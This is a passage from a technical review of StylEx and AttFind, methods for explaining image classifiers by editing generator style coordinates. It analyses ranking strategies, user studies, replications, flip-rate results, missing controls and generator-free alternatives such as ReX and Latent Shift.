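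Van de Geijn and colleagues applied Independent selection to one face with the age classifier. The five strongest coordinates added glasses, whitened the hair, covered the neck, moved the hairline back and made the hair shiny and white. Over 250 images, the top four coordinates changed glasses, hair colour, skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness, but only glasses and hair colour appeared in the list for this face. Two of the five coordinates whitened the hair, so different coordinates can change the same cue.

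Such differences have several causes. A coordinate that adds glasses can have little effect on an image of a person who already wears them. The same change may also matter more in one face than in another, because the classifier does not simply add up its cues. With a step size like the one in the X-ray code, the amount of change also depends on the coordinate's current value in the image.

Subset selection is for images where changing a single coordinate can't flip the classifier's decision. It first makes the change with the largest effect. It then tests the remaining coordinates with that change in place, adds the one with the largest further effect, and repeats this step until the decision flips. With ten candidates whose directions are known, this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs, while testing every combination would take 1,024. In an example from *Explaining in Style*, three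 changes to a photograph of a leaf each had a small effect on the probability, but together they flipped the decision.

The strategies can explain the same image quite differently. For image 1, Subset selection changes A, which raises the logit by 2.0, and then stops because a rise of 1.2 was enough to flip the decision. Independent selection with k = 2 returns both A and B, which shows that B could also have flipped it. If A darkens the mole and B adds ink, an auditor would learn about the ink only from Independent selection.

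Both strategies choose among what the paper calls "StylEx attributes", presumably the M coordinates that AttFind has already selected. If so, neither strategy could find a cue that matters only in this photograph. Testing all the style coordinates on the photograph would avoid this problem, and would take about 18,000 runs for a generator with 9,088 coordinates.

### Cues that the ranking can miss

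The removal step can hide a cue when a stronger one affects the same images. In the worked example, B can flip images 1 and 2 on its own, but AttFind finishes without listing it. If B is ink, the audit has missed the cue it was meant to find. A very high threshold keeps the images in the sample and puts B second on the list, but if the list is limited to two coordinates, C drops out. An auditor who has saved the table of effects can make both lists without running the generator again.

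AttFind also misses cues that work only in combination, because it changes one coordinate at a time. Suppose a classifier raises its melanoma logit by 3 when a mole has both a blue tint and a jagged border, but does not respond to either alone. For a mole with neither, AttFind would measure an effect of zero for both coordinates. Subset selection measures changes on top of earlier ones, but it would not favor either of these coordinates as a first choice. Testing all pairs would take 19 days for one starting image at 100 images a second, because 9,088 coordinates form about 41 million pairs, each with four combinations of directions.

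In the opposite case, either of two cues is enough for the classifier. If a mole is both dark and inked, removing only one cue leaves the other, and the classifier still labels the mole melanoma with much the same score. A search for changes that would make such moles benign therefore finds neither cue. Searching in the other direction, from pale moles without ink, can find both, because adding either one raises the melanoma logit. AttFind is therefore worth running for every class, even if only one is of interest.

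Averaging puts rare cues at a disadvantage. Suppose 3 of the 200 moles that a classifier labels melanoma have ink on them, and removing the ink raises the benign logit by 3. The mean effect is 3 × 3 / 200 = 0.045, which ranks ink below a coordinate that raises the logit by just 0.1 on every image. The removal step can help, because if other coordinates explain the 197 moles without ink, only the inked ones remain and the mean for ink rises to 3. But this happens only if the search removes those 197 moles before it has found M coordinates.

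The cue may also be missing from the sample. If one photograph in 500 contains it, about 61% of random samples of 250 will lack it. Searching in the direction that adds the cue also reduces this problem, provided that the generator has learned to draw it.

The ranking can miss a cue that is spread over many coordinates. If 20 coordinates each add a little ink and raise the logit by 0.2, changing all of them might raise it by 4, but none would pass a threshold of 1.0 on its own, so none would count as explaining any image. This may have happened with the classifier of cats and dogs, for which *Explaining in Style* needed 40 coordinates to flip most decisions. The paper attributes this to the large visual differences between the two animals. Those differences could be many separate cues or a few cues that are each spread over many coordinates, and the number of coordinates is not enough to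 tell which.

Atad and colleagues also published a search that changes many style values at once by moving w along directions computed from the generator's weights. It ranks the directions by their mean effect on the classifier and, unlike their coordinate search, discards any that raise the target score whether w moves forward or backward. A single direction could combine the 20 pieces of ink into one visible change. But each step in w shifts style values in every layer, so the same direction could easily darken the mole as well.

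## Testing whether the top-ranked coordinates are distinct

A list of top-ranked coordinates can contain the same cue more than once, as in the earlier example of the face with two coordinates for white hair. An auditor who counts these as two cues will overestimate how many the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* therefore requires coordinates to be coherent, meaning that each makes the same recognisable change in every image, and distinct, meaning that different coordinates show different cues.

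### Three meanings of "distinct"

Two changes can be distinct in three senses. People can tell them apart in the altered images, which an auditor needs to do to name the cues. A second classifier can be trained to recognise which change produced an altered image, which is how Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored DISSECT. The two changes can also flip the decision on different images. *Explaining in Style* comes close to this third sense when it says that attributes should have "complementary effects", so that changing several of them flips the decision on most images.

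Two changes can be distinct in one of these ways and not in another. Darkening a mole and adding ink look different, but they might flip the classifier's decision on exactly the same photographs. One coordinate might darken moles mainly on pale skin and another mainly on dark skin. A viewer would probably describe both as "darker mole", although they affect different images.

### Choosing between two animations

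To test whether people can tell the changes apart, the StylEx team showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk four animations per question, each flickering between an original image and its altered version. The two on the left both came from changing the same coordinate. Of the two on the right, labelled A and B, one came from changing that coordinate and the other from changing a different one. The worker had to choose whether A or B showed a change similar to those on the left, so guessing would be right half the time.

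The team used the top six coordinates for each of four classifiers. It repeated the test with six coordinates chosen from a standard StyleGAN2 by the rule of Wu and colleagues. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Classifier | StylEx | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 ± 0.047 | 0.783 ± 0.186 |
| Perceived age | 0.983 ± 0.037 | 0.85 ± 0.095 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.916 ± 0.068 | 0.91 ± 0.081 |
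| Cats or dogs | 0.933 ± 0.05 | 0.65 ± 0.18 |

The gap is widest for cats and dogs. If workers guess whenever they don't recognise the change, a score of 0.65 means they recognised it in only 30% of cases, and 0.933 means 87%.

These scores probably rest on few answers. Ten people answered each sample question on the supplementary page of *Explaining in Style*. If the team wrote one question for each of the six coordinates, each score would be the share of 60 answers that were correct. All eight scores fit this if the paper truncated some of them instead of rounding. For perceived age, five questions with ten correct answers and one with nine would give the published mean of 0.983 and standard deviation of 0.037. If so, the two methods tied on leaves, with 55 correct answers each.

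Six coordinates form 15 pairs, so six questions could compare at most six of them, and might never have compared two coordinates that look the same. Even if the test covered all 15 pairs, the average score could hide such a duplicate. If workers could only guess on one pair and answered correctly on the other 14, the score would still be 0.967.

A low score is also hard to interpret because the test measures coherence and distinctness together. The Wu coordinates for cats and dogs may look alike, each may change different things in different images, or the changes may be too faint to see.

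The comparison also doesn't show why StylEx did better, because its coordinates came from a different generator as well as a different selection rule. The team didn't run a user study with AttFind searching a generator trained without the classifier, so classifier-specific training may have contributed little to the higher scores.

The result for leaves shows that people can recognise a change that is not a decision cue. Workers recognised the Wu coordinates about as well as StylEx's, but *Explaining in Style* found that changing the Wu coordinates had little effect on the classifier.

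The study left out the classifiers of birds, wild cats and retinas. A test would be most useful for the retinal coordinates, since the team's names for the top four include both "Exudates" and "Clustered Exudates". Exudates are deposits left by fluid leaking from damaged blood vessels, so these two coordinates may well show the same cue.

### Describing the changes in words

Matching two animations is easier than saying what changed, because a worker could match them just by noticing that something moves near the eyes. In a second study, the StylEx team therefore showed other workers four animations of a single coordinate and asked them to describe the most prominent change in one to four words. This study covered only images of faces and of cats and dogs, because ordinary people were more likely to describe these in similar words.

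Every StylEx coordinate except one had a word that appeared in all its descriptions, and only two StylEx coordinates had the same most common word. Fewer than half of the Wu coordinates had such a word, and two pairs shared their most common word.

These results overstate how well the workers agreed, because workers who named the same feature sometimes disagreed on how it changed. For one coordinate of the age classifier, all six sample answers on the supplementary page mention glasses, but one worker wrote "bigger glasses", another "glasses become smaller" and another "eyeglasses become narrow". The team calls this coordinate "Add/Remove Glasses". For another coordinate, workers wrote both "thinner eyebrows" and "thicker eyebrows".

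The flickering may explain some of this, because an animation that runs back and forth has no obvious direction. An auditor who can see which image is the original would have less trouble. But a common word such as "glasses" still doesn't specify whether the classifier responds to the presence of glasses, their size or the thickness of the frame.

Counting words can also make distinct coordinates seem the same. The team named two of the top four coordinates for the cat and dog classifier "Eye Circumference" and "Eye Shape". People might use the word "eye" for both, even if they could easily tell the two changes apart.

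In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) instead tested recognition with a list of names. They showed 35 people edited photographs of birds and asked which of four listed attributes had changed, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People chose correctly in 76.5% of cases in the results labelled "StylEx", compared with 88.4% for DiffEx, the method the paper introduces.

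Participants in the DiffEx condition also saw the name that the method had assigned to the edit, so much of DiffEx's lead may come from showing them the answer. The StylEx figure may not measure StylEx's own coordinates, because five of the eight attributes in the test, such as crest presence and throat colour, are missing from the paper's list of what StylEx found for birds. Participants in this condition probably saw ordinary edited images without a name. If so, the 76.5% measures how well people can identify a clean edit with no help except four options to choose from. For crest presence and beak colour, the figure was only 68%.

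A recognisable edit can still change other things. Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how well each of the team's edits avoided unrelated changes, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Neither StylEx user study asked about this. The workers in those studies, like DISSECT's disentangler, can tell two changes apart even if both also add some ink.

### The replication by van de Geijn and colleagues

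Van de Geijn and colleagues lacked the time and computing power to retrain StylEx at full size, so they tested it in parts. They first rebuilt the network in the PyTorch programming framework (the original used TensorFlow) and copied in the weights of the public age model. This was difficult, partly because the two frameworks pad images differently. They corrected for the padding, but the classifier's probabilities still differed slightly, and their copy produced sharper reconstructions than the original.

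AttFind found the same top four attributes in this copy as in the original, although the public model gives one face a probability of 39% instead of the published 17%.

The replicators then repeated both user studies, with 30 people in each. In the test with four animations, the scores were 0.94 for perceived gender and 0.978 for perceived age, close to the original 0.96 and 0.983. The age test used only four coordinates, although the results table lists both tests as covering the top six. A shorter list leaves fewer chances for two coordinates to look alike, so the two age scores are not quite comparable.

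The age animations came from the StylEx team's supplementary material. The gender animations came from the replicators' copy, and it is unclear how the replicators made them, since they also state that only the age model was public. Either way, the result confirms that new viewers can tell apart the changes made by the original generators, though not necessarily those made by a newly trained one.

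The word study gave more mixed results. This table shows the most common word for each change and the share of people who used it.

| Images | Most common word for each change |
|---|---|
| Faces | moustache 93%, eyebrow 90%, glass 90%, eye 77%, mouth 70%, bright 37%, tooth 30% |
| Cats and dogs | ear 90%, eye 73%, mouth 73% |

Van de Geijn and colleagues write that most people agreed on a word for each change except the one in skin colour, for which "bright" was the most common. But "tooth" also falls well short of a majority. They take the different words in each row as proof that every attribute is unique. However, the row for faces combines coordinates from the age and gender classifiers, so it does not show that the coordinates on either classifier's list are distinct from one another.

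The replicators tested the training itself on handwritten 8s and 9s, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. A run of 50,000 steps took about nine hours on one GPU. The reconstruction loss often stopped falling for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but in some runs this drop never happened. The replicators suspect that a replication's success may depend partly on chance.

The replicators' report shows reconstructions from a run that succeeded, but its classifier classified every image as an "8". If the classifier's output was practically constant, the number appended to the latent code was the same for every digit, and even a poor reconstruction could not change the output, so the KL loss was always close to zero. The replicators acknowledge that this model was in effect trained without a classifier.

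This leaves two of the paper's main claims largely untested. The first is that including the classifier in training gives StyleSpace coordinates for the classifier's cues. Testing this would require comparable generators trained with and without a working classifier. The second is that StylEx works on a wide variety of images. The replicators had only the public face model and a digit model, and they never ran AttFind on the digit model. They also did not measure how many decisions the top coordinates could flip. Another replication with the same title trained its own models at low resolution and surveyed 54 people. It found the attributes identifiable "to a certain degree".

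### Measuring distinctness without human viewers

A program can compare far more images than people can. One such program is the second classifier that Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained for DISSECT, but a classifier like this can tell coordinates apart by differences that don't matter to the decision, as with the orange and violet objects.

Other researchers compare the counterfactual images in a latent space. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) measures diversity from latent differences. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) generates two counterfactuals of the same photograph and measures how far their latent changes diverge. It also defines what a complete set of counterfactuals would be. If the decision on an image x depends on the directions w₁ to w_q, there should be a counterfactual x̃_j for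 each direction, with

|cos(x − x̃_j, w_j)| ≈ 1

The absolute cosine is 1 when two changes lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Under this definition, a second shade of paint would count as a new cue only if the classifier treated it differently from the first. But nobody knows the directions w_j of a real classifier in advance, and the divergence between two counterfactuals can't replace them, since it might be large just because one of them also changed the background.

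*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which explains why a classifier labels photographs private or public, compares each image's explanations with one another. It also checks for "explanation collapse", where different images get much the same explanation. AttFind's overall list is meant to apply to many images, so this kind of repetition is not a fault in it. The collapse check would make more sense for Independent selection, because if that strategy returned the same five coordinates for every face, it would add nothing to the overall list.

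### Comparing effects across images

None of these tests shows whether two changes affect the decision on the same images. For that, one can compare the changes in the logit that AttFind already records. Let a_i and b_i be the amounts by which two coordinates raise the logit of image i. The cosine similarity of their effects is

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i·b_i / (√(Σ a_i²) · √(Σ b_i²))

The measure is 1 if the two coordinates' effects are in the same proportion on every image, and 0 if each coordinate affects only images that the other leaves unchanged.

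In the previous section's worked example, which used invented numbers, coordinates A and B both had strong effects on images 1 and 2 and hardly any on images 3 and 4, while C did the reverse. The cosine similarity is about 0.999 for A and B and about 0.05 for A and C. If A darkens the mole and B adds ink, people would immediately tell them apart, and so would a second classifier. But adding B to A would not help flip any image that A could not flip alone.

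B is therefore redundant for someone who wants to flip as many decisions as possible with few coordinates, but not for an auditor looking for the ink. High similarity between two coordinates is a reason to examine them together rather than delete one.

The cosine can also mislead when two coordinates have a moderate effect on every image. Suppose one raises the logits of four images by 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.2, and the other by 1.2, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if each image needs a rise of 1.1 to flip, the first coordinate flips only images 2 and 4 and the second only images 1 and 3. The lists of flipped images are therefore worth comparing as well.

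Even identical lists do not show whether the effects of two cues add up or whether either cue is enough by itself. Finding out requires changing both cues at once. The top six coordinates form 15 pairs, so testing every pair on 250 images would take 3,750 extra runs, or less than a minute at 100 runs a second.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for StylEx's coordinates. The closest figures are in *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024). Working with a diffusion autoencoder, Sobieski and Biecek trained a small network to predict how changes to one image's latent code would affect the classifier's output. They used this network to compute directions at right angles to one another in latent space, then moved the codes of many other images along them.

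For a smile classifier, the three best of these directions flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of decisions. If all three figures refer to the same images, the first two directions must both have flipped at least 91.4 + 78.1 − 100 = 69.5% of them. So the first direction also flipped at least 89% of the images that the second flipped. Sobieski and Biecek report that each direction changes the cheeks and mouth differently, so the directions are distinct in latent space and somewhat distinct visually, but they mostly flip the same faces.

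Some overlap is unavoidable here, because any two changes that each flip more than half of the images must flip some of the same ones. Twelve weaker directions together flipped 94.1% of the images when the researchers picked the best of the twelve for each image. That is more than the strongest single direction flipped, but it does not show how the images were divided among the twelve.

The same experiments show that a change can affect the classifier consistently without looking the same in every face. A single direction for age flipped 96% of decisions, but Sobieski and Biecek found it difficult to name one attribute that it changed in every face. It altered the skin and mouth of a woman, and mainly the upper lip of two men. If these faces had been used in the StylEx test with four animations, workers who saw the woman and one of the men on the left might not have recognised the same change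 in the other man on the right.

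## Testing whether the top-ranked coordinates are enough to flip a decision

Sufficiency is the share of images whose predicted class flips when a small set of top-ranked coordinates are changed. On leaf images, it was 91.2% for the changes chosen by StylEx but only 14.6% for those chosen by the rule of Wu and colleagues. Workers in the StylEx user study recognised both sets of leaf changes about equally well, so people may easily recognise a change that hardly affects the classifier.

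### Flip rates for six classifiers

The StylEx team ran the test on 1,000 randomly chosen images. They changed up to ten of each image's top-ranked coordinates together and counted the image as flipped if its predicted class changed at any point. An image that flips after one change therefore counts the same as one that needs all ten. *Explaining in Style* gives only the total for each classifier, so readers cannot tell how many coordinates a typical image needed.

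AttFind ranks coordinates by their average effect on the logit. The team tested it on StylEx's own generator and on an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. They also tested Wu and colleagues' rule on an ordinary StyleGAN2. This rule picks the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' rule, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, StylEx generator |
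|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with or without DME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The test left out the classifier of 200 bird species.

The first two columns show what the search contributes, and the last two show what training with the classifier contributes.

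### What the search contributes

On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the search method, AttFind. It raised the flip rate from 14.3% to 82.7% for gender and from 16.9% to 93.0% for age, without classifier-specific training. It also flipped the decision for four times as many leaves as the rule of Wu and colleagues.

AttFind had an advantage in this comparison because it selects coordinates by their effect on the same classifier used in the test. *Explaining in Style* acknowledges that the rule it compares AttFind with was not meant to explain classifiers, and uses it because no earlier method produced multi-attribute explanations for real photographs.

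Changing the coordinates that differ most between faces labelled old and young flipped the classifier's decision for only about one face in six. A coordinate's association with a label therefore poorly predicts its influence on the classifier, even for faces, where StyleGAN2 separates many attributes well.

The comparison may have two flaws. Van de Geijn and colleagues write that the original paper trained three models: StylEx with the classifier, StylEx without it, and a plain StyleGAN2. If so, the first two columns differ in generator as well as selection rule. It is also unclear whether the 1,000 test images were separate from those that AttFind searched. If they overlapped, AttFind's flip rates are probably a little too high, because the largest mean among thousands of coordinates is usually partly due to chance in that sample. Neither problem is likely to explain the 68-point gap for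 gender, but together they might explain the 7-point gap for wild cats.

### What training with the classifier contributes

For faces, classifier-specific training added 0.5 points for gender and 0.9 for age. If the two samples of 1,000 images were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 1.7 and 1.1 points, so the face results are no evidence that the training helps. The training added 9.3 points for cats and dogs, 33.0 for leaves, 47.8 for wild cats and 100 for retinas.

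A generator that could not draw glasses or white hair would produce unconvincing faces, so the discriminator already forces an ordinary StyleGAN2 to learn them. The signs of DME, by contrast, include small details such as deposits on the retina, and a retina without them still looks realistic. The ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas, and no change to its coordinates could produce a diseased one. Its flip rate was therefore zero because the generator lacked the cue, not because AttFind failed to find it.

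The zero also suggests how the team counted flips. If they had compared the altered image with the original photograph, a diseased retina would have counted as flipped whenever the generator reconstructed it as healthy. So either they compared it with the reconstruction, or the sample contained no retinas classified as diseased. If they used the reconstruction, the test does not penalise a generator for reconstructing an image in the wrong class. Measuring that would require the share of images whose class stays the same after reconstruction, which the table does not include.

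When the generator was trained with the classifier, the classifier's decision flipped for all the retina images. *Explaining in Style* reports that the top three changes to the retinas also matched known signs of the disease, which makes it less likely that the flips came from a meaningless distortion.

The paper attributes the gains on retinas and leaves to features that are "more subtle and localized" there. It does not discuss wild cats, where the gain was larger than on leaves. Lions and cheetahs differ in obvious features, such as manes and spots, that an ordinary StyleGAN2 presumably draws too. Perhaps an ordinary StyleGAN2 spreads the difference between species over many coordinates and training with the classifier concentrates it in fewer, though none of the losses directly rewards this. The gain could also be partly due to chance, since the paper does not report how much results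 vary between training runs, and van de Geijn and colleagues found that training could succeed in one run and fail in another.

Each percentage also combines flips in both directions. If half of the leaves in the sample are sick, an ordinary generator that could turn every sick leaf healthy, but only 16.4% of healthy leaves sick, would score 58.2%, the published figure. A generator that has trouble drawing disease might well behave like this. The main benefit of classifier-specific training would then be the ability to add signs of disease, and the average of the two directions would understate this benefit.

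For gender and age, running AttFind on an existing StyleGAN2 would flip almost as many decisions as running it on a generator trained with the classifier, and would avoid the week of training on eight GPUs. But a high flip rate does not show that the generator can draw every cue the classifier uses. If changing glasses and hair colour is enough to flip the decision for 93% of faces, the rate will be 93% whether or not the generator has also learned some fainter cue.

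### What the comparison leaves out

The paper says it includes ablation results for its losses, but its only comparison removes the KL loss and the appended classifier output together. Measuring their separate contributions would require training two more generators, one with only the KL loss and one with only the appended classifier output.

The loss is the more likely cause of the gain for retinas, because it directly penalises a generator that reconstructs a diseased retina as a healthy one. The cause is harder to guess for wild cats.

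The table also lacks a fourth combination, the rule of Wu and colleagues applied to the StylEx generator. On leaves, the flip rate rises by 43.6 points when AttFind replaces the rule and by another 33.0 when the classifier is added to the training. These figures depend on the order of the two steps, so adding the classifier first might have raised the rate by much more or much less than 33 points. The rule might work better after classifier-specific training, because the appended output can make the values of many coordinates differ between the classes. It might also work worse, because more coordinates would then differ between the classes without having much effect on the classifier.

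### Why cats and dogs need forty coordinates

Even with classifier-specific training, changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on only 25.0% of the cat and dog images, while changing forty flipped it on 94%. According to the paper, ten coordinates flipped so few because cats and dogs look so different.

A low flip rate means that the ten changes together have a small effect compared with everything else in the picture that favours the original class. Overconfidence in the classifier would not explain the low rate. Tripling all of a classifier's logits would push its probabilities closer to 0 and 1, but it would also triple each coordinate's effect on the logits, so exactly the same images would flip.

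Suppose the rise in the logit needed to flip an image is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across the images, and each coordinate adds 0.25. Ten coordinates would then add 2.5 and flip 25% of the images, while forty would add 10 and flip all of them. The published figures are close to this, so coordinates 11 to 40 may be about as strong as the first ten. But the figures would also fit if most images needed a rise of just over 2.5, because a few weak coordinates after the tenth would then flip most of them. Flip rates for 15, 20 and 30 coordinates, together with the logits of the unaltered images, would help distinguish these cases.

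If the later coordinates are as strong as the first ten, a person would have to examine and name forty coordinates to account for most of this classifier's decisions. Reviewing it would then be much more work than the test with four animations suggests, since that test used only six coordinates.

### A replication with newly trained generators

Van de Geijn and colleagues did not measure flip rates. They estimated that training all three models on one GPU would take at least 24 hours even for small images of handwritten digits, and more than two weeks at the original scale.

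Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) did measure sufficiency in the other replication titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They rewrote StylEx in PyTorch and trained their own models on three datasets at reduced resolution. They also ran a user study with 54 people and published more details of the training procedure.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues conclude that their results support the original claims. In their models, the attributes were distinct, sufficient to flip decisions, and identifiable by people "to a certain degree". They warn that their results can't be compared directly with the original ones because their images had much lower resolution and poorer quality.

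This shows that other people can train a StylEx model from scratch and find coordinates that flip decisions, which is useful because van de Geijn and colleagues had confirmed AttFind's results only on Google's public model. But it is a weak test of what StylEx contributes on retinas, because the advantage of classifier-specific training there depends on small details that shrinking the images removes first.

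Van der Vleuten and colleagues also measured the FID (lower is better) and found that it rose with the number of attributes they changed. Changing more coordinates to flip more decisions may therefore make the images less realistic. If the same holds for the original cat and dog model, the images with forty changes would be further from real photographs than those with ten.

FID compares whole sets of images, so it can rise without the individual pictures looking worse. If someone adds glasses to every face, the altered set contains far more glasses than the real set, and the FID rises even if each face is flawless. Comparing the altered images only with real images of the class they are meant to show would reduce this problem, and asking people to rate single images would avoid it.

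### Sufficient but not necessary

A cue can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. Ink is sufficient for a classifier to label a particular mole as melanoma if adding ink produces that label. If a mole already has ink and is labeled as melanoma, the ink is necessary when removing it changes the label.

Winkler and colleagues' photographs with surgical ink allow both checks. Without ink, the network correctly cleared 90 of the 107 benign moles. Adding ink made it flag at least 41 of these 90, so ink was often sufficient. With ink, it flagged 58 benign moles, at least 41 of which it would not have flagged otherwise. But it flagged all 23 melanomas with ink and 22 of them without it, so ink was necessary for only one. Whether a cue is necessary depends on what else in the picture favours the same decision.

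The StylEx test cannot show how much each coordinate contributes, because it changes up to ten coordinates together and reports one total. If changing ten coordinates turns a melanoma decision into a benign one, the decision depended on at least one of them, but the flip does not show which. One coordinate might cause nearly all the flips.

A high flip rate also doesn't mean that the classifier relies only on these ten features. One could check this by excluding the top ten coordinates and running AttFind on the rest. If the next ten also flipped 90% of the images, the classifier would have other cues that are just as effective. *Explaining in Style* does not report such a test. The result would matter to a developer who wants to repair the classifier, because retraining it to ignore ink may leave most melanoma decisions unchanged if the mole's colour and border are enough without the ink.

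### How large a change is allowed

The flip rate also depends on how far the program moves each coordinate, which *Explaining in Style* does not report. In the simple model for cats and dogs, if the logit kept rising in proportion, doubling every change would raise the flip rate for ten coordinates from 25% to 50% without making any of them a better explanation.

The problem is worse if the edits are larger than any difference found in real images, which the published code for chest X-rays allows. For example, a classifier might label a mole as melanoma once an edit makes it twice as dark as any mole in the training set. That would show how the classifier treats unrealistically dark moles, but the classifier might never use darkness to tell real moles apart.

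Changing ten coordinates together can produce an unnatural image even when each value is plausible. Suppose each new value is so extreme that only one image in 100 reaches it. If the coordinates were independent, only one image in 10²⁰ would reach all ten. Real coordinates are not independent, so such images could be much more common, but the combination may still be unlike anything in the data.

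A more informative test would keep every coordinate within the range found in real images and report the flip rate for several step sizes. If 80% of decisions flip when each coordinate moves only halfway to the edge of its range, the classifier clearly responds to differences of ordinary size. If most flips occur only beyond the range, the cue may have little to do with the classifier's decisions on real photographs.

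### Coordinates chosen at random

Large edits to almost any ten coordinates might also flip many decisions. The obvious control is to change ten random coordinates by the same amount and count the flips. Neither *Explaining in Style* nor van de Geijn and colleagues ran it.

Coordinates chosen by the rule of Wu and colleagues flipped only 14.3% and 16.9% of faces. Random coordinates would probably flip even fewer, because the rule at least selects coordinates associated with the label. AttFind worked about equally well on both face generators, so random coordinates probably wouldn't flip many faces in the StylEx generator either.

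For retinas, the rule's score of 0.0% gives no such reassurance, because the generator it was tested on could not draw the disease. Any ten coordinates would have scored zero. AttFind's 100% comes from a different generator, which can draw the disease and whose coordinates can all depend on the classifier's output. Many of those coordinates might affect the signs of disease a little. If random coordinates flipped 60% of the retinas in that generator, AttFind's 100% would be much less impressive than if they flipped 2%.

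A fair control would move each random coordinate in the direction that raises the target logit more on average, because AttFind chooses its directions this way. It would also test many random sets, since one set might happen to include a strong coordinate. For each set, changing up to ten coordinates on 1,000 images takes 10,000 runs of the generator and the classifier. At 100 runs a second, 100 sets would take less than three hours.

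## Whether a coordinate shows the classifier's cue or the generator's habits

Even if a coordinate flips far more decisions than a random one, it does so only in generated images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that such methods explain one black box with another, so the generator's biases mix with the classifier's reasoning. Suppose a counterfactual image shows a mole with a darker centre and a smear of ink. The image would look the same whether the classifier responds to both changes or only to the ink. In the second case, the mole is darker because the generator learned from photographs in which inked moles are usually dark.

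The paper also argues that an audit should aim for an image that is close to the original but that the classifier puts in the other class, rather than for realism. If a small change with no medical meaning turns "healthy" into "diseased", the auditor has found a fault in the classifier. But this argument leaves out the requirement that a person can name the change, which separates a counterfactual image from an adversarial example.

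### Counterfactuals without a generator

The paper's own method uses no generator. It takes images that the classifier labels positive, such as brain scans with a tumour, and finds the pixels in each that are enough for that label. A tool called ReX divides the image into four parts, covers different combinations of them with a constant value (usually zero) and runs the classifier on each result. It then subdivides the important parts and repeats the process from other starting divisions to rank the pixels. Starting with the highest-ranked, ReX adds pixels until they produce the positive label with everything else covered.

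Such a set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if none of them can be left out. A complete explanation must also be necessary, so the label must change when those pixels are covered and the rest of the image stays visible.

To explain why the classifier called another scan healthy, the method works as follows:

1. Find the positive image that is closest to the scan, pixel by pixel.
2. List the pixel values in that image's explanation, without duplicates and in order.
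3. Place a small rectangle on the scan, at the position the explanation had in the positive image.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Take larger steps until the label changes or the scan has changed too much. If it has, try a larger rectangle.

A final step smooths the rectangle's edges. A clinician can also choose where to put the rectangle, to test whether changing a particular structure would change the decision. The paper calls the procedure deterministic, but it is so only once the explanations are stored, because ReX starts from random divisions.

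The researchers tested the method on 560 brain-scan slices and 277 skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. They compared it with GANterfactual and with MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. An altered image counted as a success only if its label changed and it stayed within a set LPIPS distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain-scan slices within a distance of 0.25 and on 67% of the skin lesions within 0.48. At larger distances, GANterfactual and MoPaDi both succeeded on more skin lesions, but they often replaced much of the picture.

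Every brain image that GANterfactual generated was at least as far from its original, measured pixel by pixel, as the 99th percentile of distances between different images in the collection. The generated images also resembled one another much more than the originals did. The researchers take this as evidence that the GAN had learned one simple transformation for all images, but add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made the problem worse. They therefore could not fully separate the GAN's contribution from the classifier's, which is the difficulty their objection describes.

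The comparison is limited because the researchers trained both generators with default settings on small datasets (the brain scans came from 110 patients) and did not test StylEx. A distance-based score also favours a method that alters one small rectangle and stops as soon as the label changes.

More importantly, the list in step 2 holds pixel values without their positions, so the method can make a patch brighter or darker but does not copy the shape or texture of a tumour. If a melanoma classifier responded to jagged borders, the altered image might flip the label without showing a jagged border. The method removes the generator's habits, but its results also depend on which positive images are in the reference set, as the researchers acknowledge, and on how the classifier treats scans with large areas set to zero.

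*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that counterfactuals which depend on a classifier inherit its biases, such as its sensitivity to shortcuts. It therefore leaves out the classifier and directly compares images of healthy people with images of patients. This makes sense for studying a disease, but an audit needs the classifier because its biases are what the auditor wants to see.

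### An autoencoder trained without the classifier

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, keep a generating network but train it without the classifier. They use a plain autoencoder, an encoder E and a decoder D that learn only to reproduce chest X-rays. The classifier f comes in afterwards. For a latent code z = E(x), the method computes how the classifier's output would change with each number in the code, and moves the code in that direction:

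z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x_λ = D(z_λ)

The classifier's output should rise when λ is positive and fall when it is negative. The images generated at a series of λ values form a short video, and the largest change at each pixel gives a heatmap. Cohen and colleagues chose the range of λ so that the output fell by 30% and rose by 5%, because the signs of disease were clearest when the video removed them.

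The same autoencoder can be used to explain any number of classifiers, which is a good partial answer to the objection. If the explanation changes while the autoencoder stays the same, the classifiers must differ. In one example, a classifier from JF Healthcare seemed to use mostly one side of an enlarged heart, while another used both sides. Two StylEx models can't be compared as cleanly, because each classifier has its own generator.

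Cohen and colleagues also replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. An explanation that stays the same after this can't depend on what the classifier has learned. Their heatmaps changed faster than those of three gradient methods. One of these, guided backpropagation, gave much the same heatmap even after they had randomized a large part of the network.

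A StylEx user could run AttFind on one generator with two classifiers, the trained one and one with random weights. Coordinates that rank high for both probably do so only because they change many pixels.

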